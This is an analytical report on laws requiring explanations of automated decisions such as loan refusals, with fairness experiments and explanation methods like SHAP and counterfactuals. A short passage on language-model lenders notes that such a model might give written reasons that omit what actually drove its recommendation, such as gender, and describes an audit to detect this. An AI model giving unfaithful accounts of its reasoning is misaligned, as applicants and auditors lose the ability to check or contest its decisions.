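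Platforms must explain their most serious decisions without being asked. A platform that restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay for work, must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a driver usually has to request an explanation and may wait a month for it without any income from the app.

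The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account, which rules out fully automated deactivations like those in the Uber case.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

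The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B explicitly rejects two common evasions: saying that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. It would therefore be unlawful to give the empty reason in the loan example, "Your application does not qualify under our rules".

The official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary. But the lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to repayment.

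The commentary also describes two ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that, on average, those who just passed earn €50,000, owe €8,000 and have been in their job for 3.2 years, which gives exactly 400 points.

| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below applicants who just passed |
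|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 |
| Debt | 8 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 2 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces job tenure and income, and the second produces income and debt. Both notices would be accurate, so a lender that would rather not discuss job tenure could choose the second method, much as a European agency can choose between accurate rankings.

Complex models make it harder to identify the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. These circulars interpret the law and do not create new duties, so if the Bureau withdrew them, lenders would still have to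 give specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's rules cover significant automated decisions, such as those about housing, education, employment, healthcare and lending. Before using technology to make such a decision, a business must tell people what the technology is for and how it works. People can then request information about their own case, including enough about the system's logic to understand how it processed their data. They can often opt out of the automated decision, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The business may withhold trade secrets, whereas in the EU a regulator or court decides whether a company can do so.

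The California rules may do little for borrowers, even though they mention lending. The state privacy law behind them exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute, and most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant falls under that exemption. A refused borrower in California would therefore depend mainly on the federal notice. Rejected tenants and job applicants are more likely to benefit from the new rules.

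The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under Articles 22A to 22D, organisations may make fully automated decisions much more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive data. They must give people information about significant decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The articles do not define what this information must include. UK courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment but do not have to follow it. A British applicant is therefore less certain than an Austrian one of learning how the lender used their data.

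### What the refused applicant would receive

Suppose the loan in the running example is an unsecured consumer loan and the lender refuses it after 20 November 2026. The texts below are plausible ways to comply, but no court has approved their wording.

| Law | When the applicant gets it | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Usually within a month of asking | Our computer gave you 370 points, and we lend at 400. It added points for your income (€40,000) and your time in your job (3 years) and subtracted points for your debt (€10,000). You would have succeeded with an income of €55,000, a debt of €2,500 or six years in the job. |
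| Consumer Credit Directive | After asking | The same text, followed by: The score alone decided the result. The computer does not check whether these figures are up to date. You can give us your view and ask an employee to review the score and the refusal. |
| US rule | Within 30 days of the completed application, or of asking if the lender leaves the reasons out of its notice | We refused your application because of your length of employment and because your income is insufficient for the amount of credit requested. |

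The American notice is the shortest, and the applicant may receive it without asking. It contains no figures, pass mark or counterfactual. A European lender that disclosed so little would probably breach the GDPR.

The difference matters a great deal if the debt on file is wrong and the lender should have approved the loan. Both European texts show the wrong figure. The American notice doesn't mention debt, because debt lowered the applicant's score, relative to the average applicant's, less than income or job tenure did. The applicant might still find the mistake if the figure came from a credit report, since another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy. If the lender mistyped the figure, the applicant couldn't find the mistake this way.

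## Do explanations that satisfy the law also seem fair?

Some of the information that European law requires, especially the reasons for the person's own result, would probably make a refusal seem fairer. But the evidence for this comes from notices that researchers wrote for experiments. None of the main experiments asked people how fair a decision seemed after they had requested an explanation from a company and read its reply. Tests of real requests suggest that many people never receive a usable explanation.

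### Matching the law to the experiments

Under the GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, a refused applicant may be entitled to up to six kinds of information. The table matches each kind to the aspect of perceived fairness it could affect.

| What the applicant learns | Facet it could affect | What the experiments found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer made the decision | Procedural and overall | No benefit, and often lower ratings | Fairly strong |
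| Which data it used | Informational | A small rise that could be chance | Weak |
| The logic | Informational, and overall if applied to the case | A small rise for a general rule, a large one for reasons about the case | Strong for reasons about the case |
| The consequences | Informational | Not tested separately | None |
| How different data would have changed the result | Informational and overall | A clear rise in both | Strong |
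| How to contest the decision | Procedural | A rise when people read about an appeal, none in an experiment on contesting decisions | Mixed |

Telling people that a computer made a decision does little to improve their ratings of it. In the German experiment on public authorities, refusals labelled as automated scored lower than those signed by an official. Martin and Waldman (2022) also found no benefit from telling people in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* They ran nine surveys of American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 384 to 538 people. Participants read 20 to 30 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and insurance claims, and rated each decision's legitimacy on a slider from −100 to 100.

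In some scenarios the organisation told people that a computer program had made the decision. In others it mentioned an outside audit, an impact assessment, a professional who oversaw the system or an appeal to a review board. Martin and Waldman conclude that only the appeal made decisions seem more legitimate. They infer that procedural safeguards like the GDPR's will do little to win public acceptance, and suggest that lawmakers consider limiting which data companies may use.

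The surveys don't support that inference for explanations, because none of the scenarios gave a reason for the result. They tested only notice that the decision was automated, which is just the first thing the GDPR requires. Notice can also be useful without raising ratings, since an applicant who doesn't know that a computer made the decision has little reason to ask how.

The experiments support the requirements about logic more. In the German experiment, reasons about the individual case, whether causal or counterfactual, raised ratings of automated refusals much more than a general rule did. The 2025 judgment also requires an explanation of the individual case, so the law roughly matches what people respond to on this point.

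The consequences are harder to assess. A refused applicant already knows the main one, but might not know whether the refusal will affect an application to another lender.

Nothing in the table directly concerns distributive or interpersonal fairness. How the company handles applicants' requests may affect whether they feel respected, and the law regulates this handling mainly through deadlines and a requirement to use plain language.

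### Why a legal duty may not have the same effect

Binns and colleagues chose their four explanation styles because each could plausibly meet or exceed the GDPR's requirements. But companies that have to explain their decisions write their own text, and people read it in very different circumstances from those in the study. So even if people rate decisions more highly after reading the study's explanations, a legal duty to explain may not make decisions seem fairer.

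| | In most experiments | Under the GDPR | Likely effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose case it is | A stranger's | The reader's own | Unclear, because people may read more closely but also resent more |
| What the reader can lose | Nothing | A loan, a job or an income | Lower ratings, though the explanation might matter more |
| When the explanation arrives | With the decision | Often weeks later, after a request | Unclear, because opinions may have hardened |
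| Who writes it | Researchers who want it to be clear | A company, often with its lawyers | A smaller benefit |
| Who reads it | Everyone in the group, for pay | People who ask for it | Little change in the average |

The last row may matter most. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them ask for an explanation, and the explanation raises their ratings by 1.2 points, the largest gain in the German experiment. The average across all 1,000 rises by only 0.06 points. Putting the same explanation in every refusal letter could raise the average by up to 1.2 points.

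General notices, which everyone receives before any decision, do not solve this problem. Click records show that shoppers spend almost no time on pages of legal information. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, have agreed to read the text, and researchers often exclude those who fail an attention check.

Real losses are also hard to reproduce in experiments. Wang and colleagues came closest with their experiment on the Masters qualification, but they gave workers no reasons for their own results, so they did not test an explanation that would satisfy the law.

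### A test of realistic credit notices

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the United Kingdom, has published one of the closest tests of the explanations a borrower might receive. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for a credit card. Each person saw five decisions and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging them. Two decisions were correct, and the other three were wrong because the lender had used incorrect data, relied too heavily on one factor or ignored a relevant one.

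The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the notices. One version listed six facts about the applicant, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each figure. A second listed only the facts that the algorithm had considered, with their importance and effect. A third combined features of both, and a fourth added the exact rule. For one successful applicant, the rule was to accept anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the last 24 months, which means none of either.

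People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average their judgements were worse. The list of six facts produced the best judgements overall. It helped people notice faults in the algorithm's logic, but it made them less likely to notice incorrect data.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Errors may be harder to spot when there is more information, and people who see a rule may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. In the loan example, an applicant might overlook the wrong debt figure in a long list, or confirm that 370 is below 400 and stop there.

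The experiment measured confidence, not perceived fairness, and the cases were still imaginary. The notices also told applicants that the algorithm assisted credit officers and did not decide alone, so the GDPR's duty to explain might not cover such decisions. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a legal notice by how people feel about it. The CJEU wants explanations to help people challenge decisions, and in this experiment the notices that gave people more confidence left them less able to do so.

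### What companies send when people ask

Companies often fail to answer requests for personal data properly. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests from the group's own cases since 2018. Companies answered 16.5% of them satisfactorily and 53.7% incompletely, and gave no answer to almost 30%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. noyb campaigns against companies it suspects of breaking data protection law, and many of the requests went to large technology firms. noyb also counted requests for any personal data, not only requests for explanations of automated decisions.

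Tests with insurers address the question more directly. Between December 2018 and May 2021, volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 home insurers for meaningful information about how they set premiums automatically, and 24 replied. Many named typical factors, such as the customer's address or age, without connecting them to the customer's own premium. Two Danish insurers did better, giving the customer's own details and the exact discounts. Others denied that they made automated decisions, and one Finnish insurer argued that a price is an offer, not a decision.

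In spring 2021, twelve policyholders in Germany sent identically worded requests to eleven household insurers. Ten insurers answered, nine of them within the legal limit of one month. The answers ranged from three sentences to six pages. One insurer sent a consent form for advertising, and another referred its customer to the wrong article of the industry's code of conduct. Two insurers cited trade secrets. Two customers of the same company received different answers, one a list of factors and the other a description of the calculation.

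The best reply listed everything the insurer had used and how much each item counted. The customer could see what might lower her premium and could, in principle, compare the insurer with others. Customers whose insurers had not addressed their question felt less certain than before they asked. One man complained, before his answer arrived, that the insurer was doing the bare minimum and leaving most of the work to him. His complaint is close to one about interpersonal fairness, though nobody measured it with a questionnaire.

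Some of these replies may have been lawful. An insurance premium does not always count as an Article 22 decision, and all the requests came before the 2025 judgment on what an explanation must contain. The replies show how little people can receive under a duty to explain, but not how fair a decision seems after a fully lawful explanation.

Earlier tests found similar problems. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) describes a study by Bowyer and colleagues in which ten people each made four or five requests and encountered poor answers and breaches of the law. It also describes interviews with 13 households that had requested their data from loyalty schemes, from which Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that companies should give detailed answers to prevent mistrust. This conclusion fits the older finding that an inadequate explanation can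 do harm.

Poor organisation causes some of these failures. The board of European data protection regulators identifies a lack of documented internal procedures as a problem and recommends that the right people within a company discuss each request from the start (EDPB, 2025). One of the German policyholders phoned her insurer after two months without an answer and learned that nobody read the data protection mailbox.

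Platform workers may need an organisation to request their data for them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group, processed more than 500 access requests in eight months for workers at companies including Uber and Deliveroo, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Workers sign a mandate and prove their identity, but the group reports that most gig economy companies reject this process. Individual requests can also fail. Of ten food couriers who learned about the right of access during one researcher's fieldwork, six asked for their data, and four received it and agreed to share it.

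### Does a right to contest do more than an explanation?

Experiments suggest that a decision seems fairer to people when they read that it can be appealed. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, while explanations had no significant effect. In surveys by Martin and Waldman, mentioning an appeal also raised the legitimacy score of decisions with a bad outcome, from −4.07 when the scenario mentioned no safeguards to 17.89. After a good outcome, the appeal made almost no difference.

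The 22-point rise compares scores from separate surveys with different participants, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the later survey, an appeal scored only about 8 points higher than simply telling people that the decision was automated, averaged over good and bad outcomes. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 27 points in the same survey.

An appeal also did little for decisions that people found offensive. Decisions that were based partly on race and had a bad outcome scored −43.59 without an appeal and −33.17 with one. People had good reason to reject these decisions with or without an appeal.

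*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an experiment that tested several ways to appeal unfavourable decisions by social media moderation algorithms. None of them improved perceived fairness, accountability or trustworthiness. *AppealMod* (2023), a later paper on how moderators handle appeals, also notes that the experiment found no differences in fairness ratings between appeal processes.

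One possible explanation is that people think better of an appeal process when they read about it than when they use it. People who read that a bank customer can contest a refusal may imagine a prompt and careful review, which social media users often have not received. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of 519 users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision. Some had received no instructions on how to appeal, and others complained that they got no reply or could not reach a person. Another 245 had not appealed, in some cases because they expected no response. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) describes similar obstacles for people who had lost content or accounts. But social media differs from lending, so a bank's appeal process might be better received.

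The choice of reviewer may matter too. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research on human decision-makers in which people thought a review was less fair when the same person conducted it than when someone new did. Yet in the loan experiment, sending new information back to the same system did about as well as a fresh decision by a human. Each participant saw only one kind of appeal, and they might have preferred the human if they could have compared the two.

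People may prefer human reviewers for reasons other than fairness. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a good result, and that they see humans as easier to influence than algorithms. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly. But a reviewer who is easy to influence could give some applicants an unfair advantage.

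The right to contest a decision may not improve perceptions of its overall fairness more than an explanation does. The causal reason in Germany raised ratings by about 20% of the rating scale, while the appeal in the legitimacy surveys raised them by 4% of the scale compared with bare notice, or 11% for bad outcomes compared with no safeguard. The comparison is crude because the experiments used different questions, countries and decisions, but it doesn't support favouring appeals over explanations of the individual case.

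People often need the explanation before they can appeal. The credit notices in the FCA experiment stated that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave "a valid, appropriate reason". An applicant who receives a bare refusal has no such reason to give, but one who spots a wrong figure in the notice can send proof of the right one.

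## Can present explanation methods deliver what the law asks for?

Current methods can exactly explain a formula as simple as the lender's. For a complex model, they can still produce true statements about a single result, but the lender can largely choose which one the applicant receives, and many would not expose a mistake. This matters because European law requires an account of the procedure actually applied that is good enough for the person to challenge the decision.

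The two main methods are feature attributions and counterfactuals. Both are usually post-hoc, meaning a separate program computes the explanation after the model has produced its result.

### Calculating an attribution

In the loan formula, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's gap from the average.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
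| Income (€1,000s) | 2 | 40 | 45 | 2 × (40 − 45) = −10 |
| Debt (€1,000s) | −4 | 10 | 8 | −4 × (10 − 8) = −8 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 × (3 − 5) = −20 |
| Total | | | | −38 = 370 − 408 |

A complex model has no fixed weights, so programs need a more general calculation. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort. The Shapley value of input *j* is:

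φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. The term v(S) is the model's average result when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people's files. In effect, the program replaces other people's values with the applicant's, one input at a time and in every possible order, and averages how much the result changes when it replaces input *j*.

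The order makes no difference with the loan formula, because an extra €1,000 of debt always subtracts 4 points. The Shapley values are therefore the three contributions in the table. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that attributions are this straightforward for any additive model, one that calculates a value from each input separately and adds up the results.

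The numbers are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose the lender scraps the points for debt and job tenure, and instead subtracts 30 points from anyone who owes more than €8,000 and has spent less than five years in their job. The applicant meets both conditions and loses 30 points. The lender could divide up that loss in several ways:

| Calculation | Debt | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|
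| Shapley values, compared with someone who owes €5,000 and has six years in the job | −15 | −15 |
| Shapley values, compared with someone who owes €12,000 and has six years in the job | 0 | −30 |
| Effect of fixing one problem and leaving the other | −30 | −30 |

Every row is accurate, but an applicant who reads that debt took 15 points off their score will probably expect to gain 15 points by paying it off, when the true gain is 30. An applicant who reads that debt took off no points has little reason to look at the debt figure.

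Günther and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one they examined, the SHAP values for age rose with age, which suggests the model would give an older patient a higher risk. But when they changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. The SHAP values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and a chart of only the SHAP values for age doesn't show this.

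### Finding a counterfactual

A counterfactual program searches for the nearest altered file that would get a different result. If *x* is the applicant's file, *x*′ an altered file and *f* the score, the task is:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to f(*x*′) ≥ 400

The applicant could make up the missing 30 points with €15,000 more income, €7,500 less debt or three more years in the job. To choose between these changes, the program must compare euros with years. It can do this by dividing each change by how much applicants typically differ on that input. If they typically differ by €15,000 in income, €5,000 in debt and four years in job tenure, the three changes have sizes of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.75.

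| How the program measures distance | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| It adds up the sizes of the changes | Six years in the job |
| It adds them up but treats job tenure as fixed | An income of €55,000 |
| It uses straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squares) | An income of about €44,700, a debt of €9,000 and 4.7 years in the job |

The last option spreads the 30 points over all three inputs because squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Nothing in the data shows which measure is right.

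When a model is complex, an explanation method may give different answers even with the same settings. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that the counterfactual program DiCE starts its search at random and can return different results on each run. Two applicants with identical files might therefore receive different advice, though both could be true.

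### A wrong figure in the file

In the earlier case, the file shows a debt of €10,000 but the applicant owes only €2,000, so the correct score is 402 and the refusal was a mistake. Every notice in the next table accurately describes how the formula treated the data on file.

| Content of the notice | Would the applicant notice the error? |
|---|---|
| An income of €55,000 would have been enough | No |
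| Six years in the job would have been enough | No |
| A debt of €2,500 would have been enough | Yes, because the applicant already owes less |
| The two largest contributions: job tenure (−20) and income (−10) | No |
| All three contributions, without the values | Perhaps, if the applicant knows that €2,000 is less than most people owe |
| The values used: €40,000, €10,000 and 3 years | Yes, if the applicant reads the debt figure |

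The income counterfactual is also bad advice, because with the correct debt an income of €39,000 would have been enough, and the applicant already earns more than that. The attribution is also misleading. On the true figures, debt *raised* the score by 24 points compared with the average applicant (−4 × (2 − 8) = 24).

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss almost the same case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers was already below it and discover the error. But errors like this are more or less random, so nothing ensures that the bank will send that counterfactual rather than one about, say, her deposit. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to ask applicants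 to confirm the data it holds.

One advantage of counterfactuals is that, in the loan formula, a counterfactual about a single input reveals an error in that input exactly when the error changed the result. If the true debt were €5,000, the correct score would be 390 and the refusal would stand. The applicant would learn that a debt of €2,500 would have been enough and would see no sign of an error. A lender that gave one counterfactual for every input would let applicants catch any single error that caused the refusal, without making them check figures that made no difference. This might suit people who miss errors in long lists of data, as many did in the FCA's experiment with credit notices. It would not reveal two smaller errors that changed the result only in combination, and it may fail in a complex model where more income does not always help.

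### Grounds for challenging a decision

Besides a wrong figure, reasons to challenge a refusal include discrimination and a model that is wrong about the applicant even though its data are correct. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formally define what it means for a decision to be mistaken by the lender's own standards.

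Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying, p(*x*), is above a threshold τ, where *x* stands for the true facts about the applicant. The lender does not know p or *x*, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the data on file, *x̃*, and approves people when p̂(*x̃*) is above τ. The decision can be wrong because the estimate or the data are inaccurate. Even when both are accurate, it can be wrong about an individual, since some people with a low probability of repaying would have repaid.

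Freiesleben and colleagues then examine what applicants could establish with three common methods: counterfactuals, LIME (which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant) and Anchors (which finds a short rule that is enough to determine the result). In one of their examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would make approval more likely. Most people would find that odd, and they would be right to suspect the model. But this shows only that the model makes errors somewhere among similar applicants, and the refusal of this applicant could still be correct.

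They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing the decision:

- The lender could have chosen another model that is equally well supported and gives this applicant a different result.
- The file contains a wrong value, and correcting it would change the result.
- The lender overlooked a fact that would have changed the result, such as large savings that the loan formula ignores.

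Attributions and counterfactuals normally contain none of these. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. The right to see one's own data is the clearest example, because it covers the second kind of evidence.

Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They count information as useful for a challenge if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. The two papers also differ in what the applicant contributes. Freiesleben and colleagues combine explanations with general expectations, such as that a higher income should help. Aisha, the applicant in Huang and Grote's example, combines an explanation with a fact about herself. A counterfactual about debt becomes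 strong evidence when the applicant has a bank statement showing the true figure.

People can also use personal knowledge to recognize when a model's general pattern does not apply to them. In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the risk would be lower if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. He therefore has good reason to doubt the prediction, though he needs quite a lot of medical knowledge to see this.

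The right counterfactual can be most powerful in discrimination cases. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is easy to understand and may be enough by itself for the applicant to demand a review. Other cases need more evidence, such as that of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who lost the chance of several low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test scores would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his scores reflected his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the work.

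Programs designed to give advice will seldom produce these counterfactuals, because they leave out characteristics that people cannot change. Testing for discrimination also requires many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with five there are 31. If the employer chooses which results to disclose, it can omit the damaging ones.

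Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. The applicant in the loan example could then ask about debt without waiting for the lender to mention it. The number is limited because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. With a limit, though, people may use their questions on the wrong inputs.

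### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues defend post-hoc methods as long as the provider states what each explanation does and doesn't show. They propose Explanation Cards, which pair an explanation with a plain-language account of when it holds.

Günther and colleagues start from what people assume when they read a counterfactual. Someone who learns that €14,000 in the bank would have been enough will assume that €16,000 would be too, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when they are older and some of their other details have changed. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues show a model in which working more hours than the counterfactual specifies would lead to another refusal.

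They prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about a model's behaviour only if it still works when the new values change slightly or if similar applicants could rely on the same change. Either condition is enough. The provider can check these conditions because it has the model, but the applicant cannot.

The sample card comes from a simple model trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant without savings should open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants could change the result.

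The loan formula shows why such conditions matter. People usually get a large pay rise by changing employer. If the applicant takes a new job at €55,000 and reapplies straight away, the score is 300 + 110 − 40 + 0 = 370, the same as before. A card could prevent this disappointment by adding one sentence: "An income of €55,000 is enough only if you have at least three years in your current job and owe no more than €10,000."

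That sentence would not help an applicant whose file contains the wrong debt, since someone who owes €2,000 meets the condition and sees nothing wrong. The cards address over-interpretation, which is a real problem, as most people in Xuan and colleagues' experiment failed to recognise what a counterfactual left open. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people read the cards correctly. Their card for SHAP, written for doctors, is much more technical.

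A card can also show that an explanation is useless, for example when its advice holds only for a tiny range of values or its attributions do not match how the model behaves. The lender must then find another explanation, because the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues asked which explanation methods come closest to what the AI Act requires. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation leaves out inputs that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They started with estimates from ChatGPT, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires.

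The paper requires faithfulness, robustness and simplicity for Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation. Each method receives a weighted average in each category, and its overall score is the average of the three. The paper lists the three highest overall scores. The figures for DiCE and LIME come from applying the same formula to the paper's ratings.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
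|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends heavily on a judgement about its stability, which Sovrano and colleagues rate 4 out of 5. They rate DiCE and Anchors 1. Günther and colleagues show a model in which patients of nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs. If SHAP were also rated 1 for stability with such a model, its overall score would fall to 0.67, level with DiCE. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking holds under small changes in the legal weights, but that test did not vary the ratings themselves.

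The three scoring categories also don't measure whether an explanation would help a refused applicant discover a wrong figure or an overlooked fact. SHAP could score perfectly on all three and still produce the notice that lists only job tenure and income. Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

Others doubt that better methods would be enough. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber finds that most research meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so. Górski argues that the methods mainly help technical staff look for faults in a model. He mentions tax lawyers who found technical explanations completely unlike the reasoning they were used to. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes rights to explanation as a reassuring but misleading answer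 to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

The mismatch is real for a model with thousands of interacting inputs, but it hardly exists for the loan formula, which a lawyer could read and dispute like any other rule. The case for post-hoc methods is that many organisations already use such complex models, and that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce, work with any model and make sense to people without training. A true but partial explanation of a complex model is more useful to an applicant than no explanation, if the applicant also sees the data and knows that the explanation is partial.

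### Decisions made with language models

A language model can read a whole application, including letters and bank statements, and explain its recommendation in plain language. This explanation may be easier to follow than a list of attributions. But it is generated text, and nothing guarantees that the factors it mentions are the ones that determined the recommendation.

An auditor can test whether a language model's written reasons include what affected its recommendation by changing a detail that should make no difference. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 loan files twice, altering only the applicant's gender, and the recommendation changes in 80 of them. If the written reasons mention gender in 5 of those cases, the reasons in the other 75 leave out something that affected the result. The auditor would also have to run some unaltered files twice, because a language model can answer the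 same question differently each time. An applicant cannot run this test because they have only their own file and decision letter.

Training could make the written reasons less faithful. If a lender trained a model until the reasons in its letters looked acceptable, the model might stop mentioning gender but still be influenced by it. Applicants would probably rate those letters as fairer.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that adding SHAP or LIME would not solve this. Small changes to an application can produce very different explanations, and a person who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation made by a separate program. That objection applies more to LIME than to counterfactuals, which a lender can test on the model itself. For example, the lender can change the income in the file to €55,000, run the language model again several times and see whether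 it recommends approval.

Leonelli would change the system instead of explaining its decisions afterwards. Experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts with explicit probabilities for how they affect one another. For a welfare benefit, the facts would include employment, income, residence and past contributions. The language model would only extract these facts from the documents, and the network would derive the conclusion from them. If the extracted facts did not fit together, the network would trigger the language model to reread the documents. A claimant could then dispute a particular fact or link in the diagram.

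This design has not been tested in an experiment, and Leonelli regards the step from ordinary language to the network's fixed categories as unsolved. The loan example suggests a simpler version, in which a language model takes the three figures from the payslips and bank statements and the lender applies the formula to them. The lender could then explain the decision exactly. The applicant would still need to see the figures, because the model could mistake a €10,000 credit limit for a €10,000 debt and put the same error back in the file.

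## What explanation should the law require?

The best explanation depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants to reapply next year needs to know what to change, one who suspects a mistake needs to see the data, and citizens who want to know whether lenders treat women fairly need figures for all applicants. The strongest case is for requiring both a short letter about the applicant's own result and information about the whole system that outsiders can check. According to *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026), the CJEU's 2025 judgment arguably confirmed a legal right to an explanation, but some philosophers deny that people have a moral right to one.

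| Purpose | Who should receive the explanation | What the lender would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | Applicants | The rule, the reasons for it and what helps people to meet it |
| Legitimate use of power | The public, or someone acting for it | How the system works and who is responsible for it |
| Due consideration | Applicants, if anyone | That it had good reasons and looked at the relevant facts |
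| Recourse | Refused applicants | Changes that would lead to approval |
| Error correction | Refused applicants | The data it used and how they affected the result |

### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives an influential argument that people have a moral right to explanations. It uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may do. On this account, people have a right if the limit it sets protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden.

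The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, to follow them in pursuit of one's own goals, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid. She argues that opaque rules threaten all three, whether a computer or a bureaucracy applies them.

People need to know a rule to influence it, challenge it or plan. To influence or challenge it, they also need to know the main reasons for it, and to plan, they need to know what generally produces the result it rewards. The lender would therefore have to explain why it counts job tenure and what tends to help borrowers repay. A counterfactual, by contrast, describes only how the output of the lender's model would change if the data were different.

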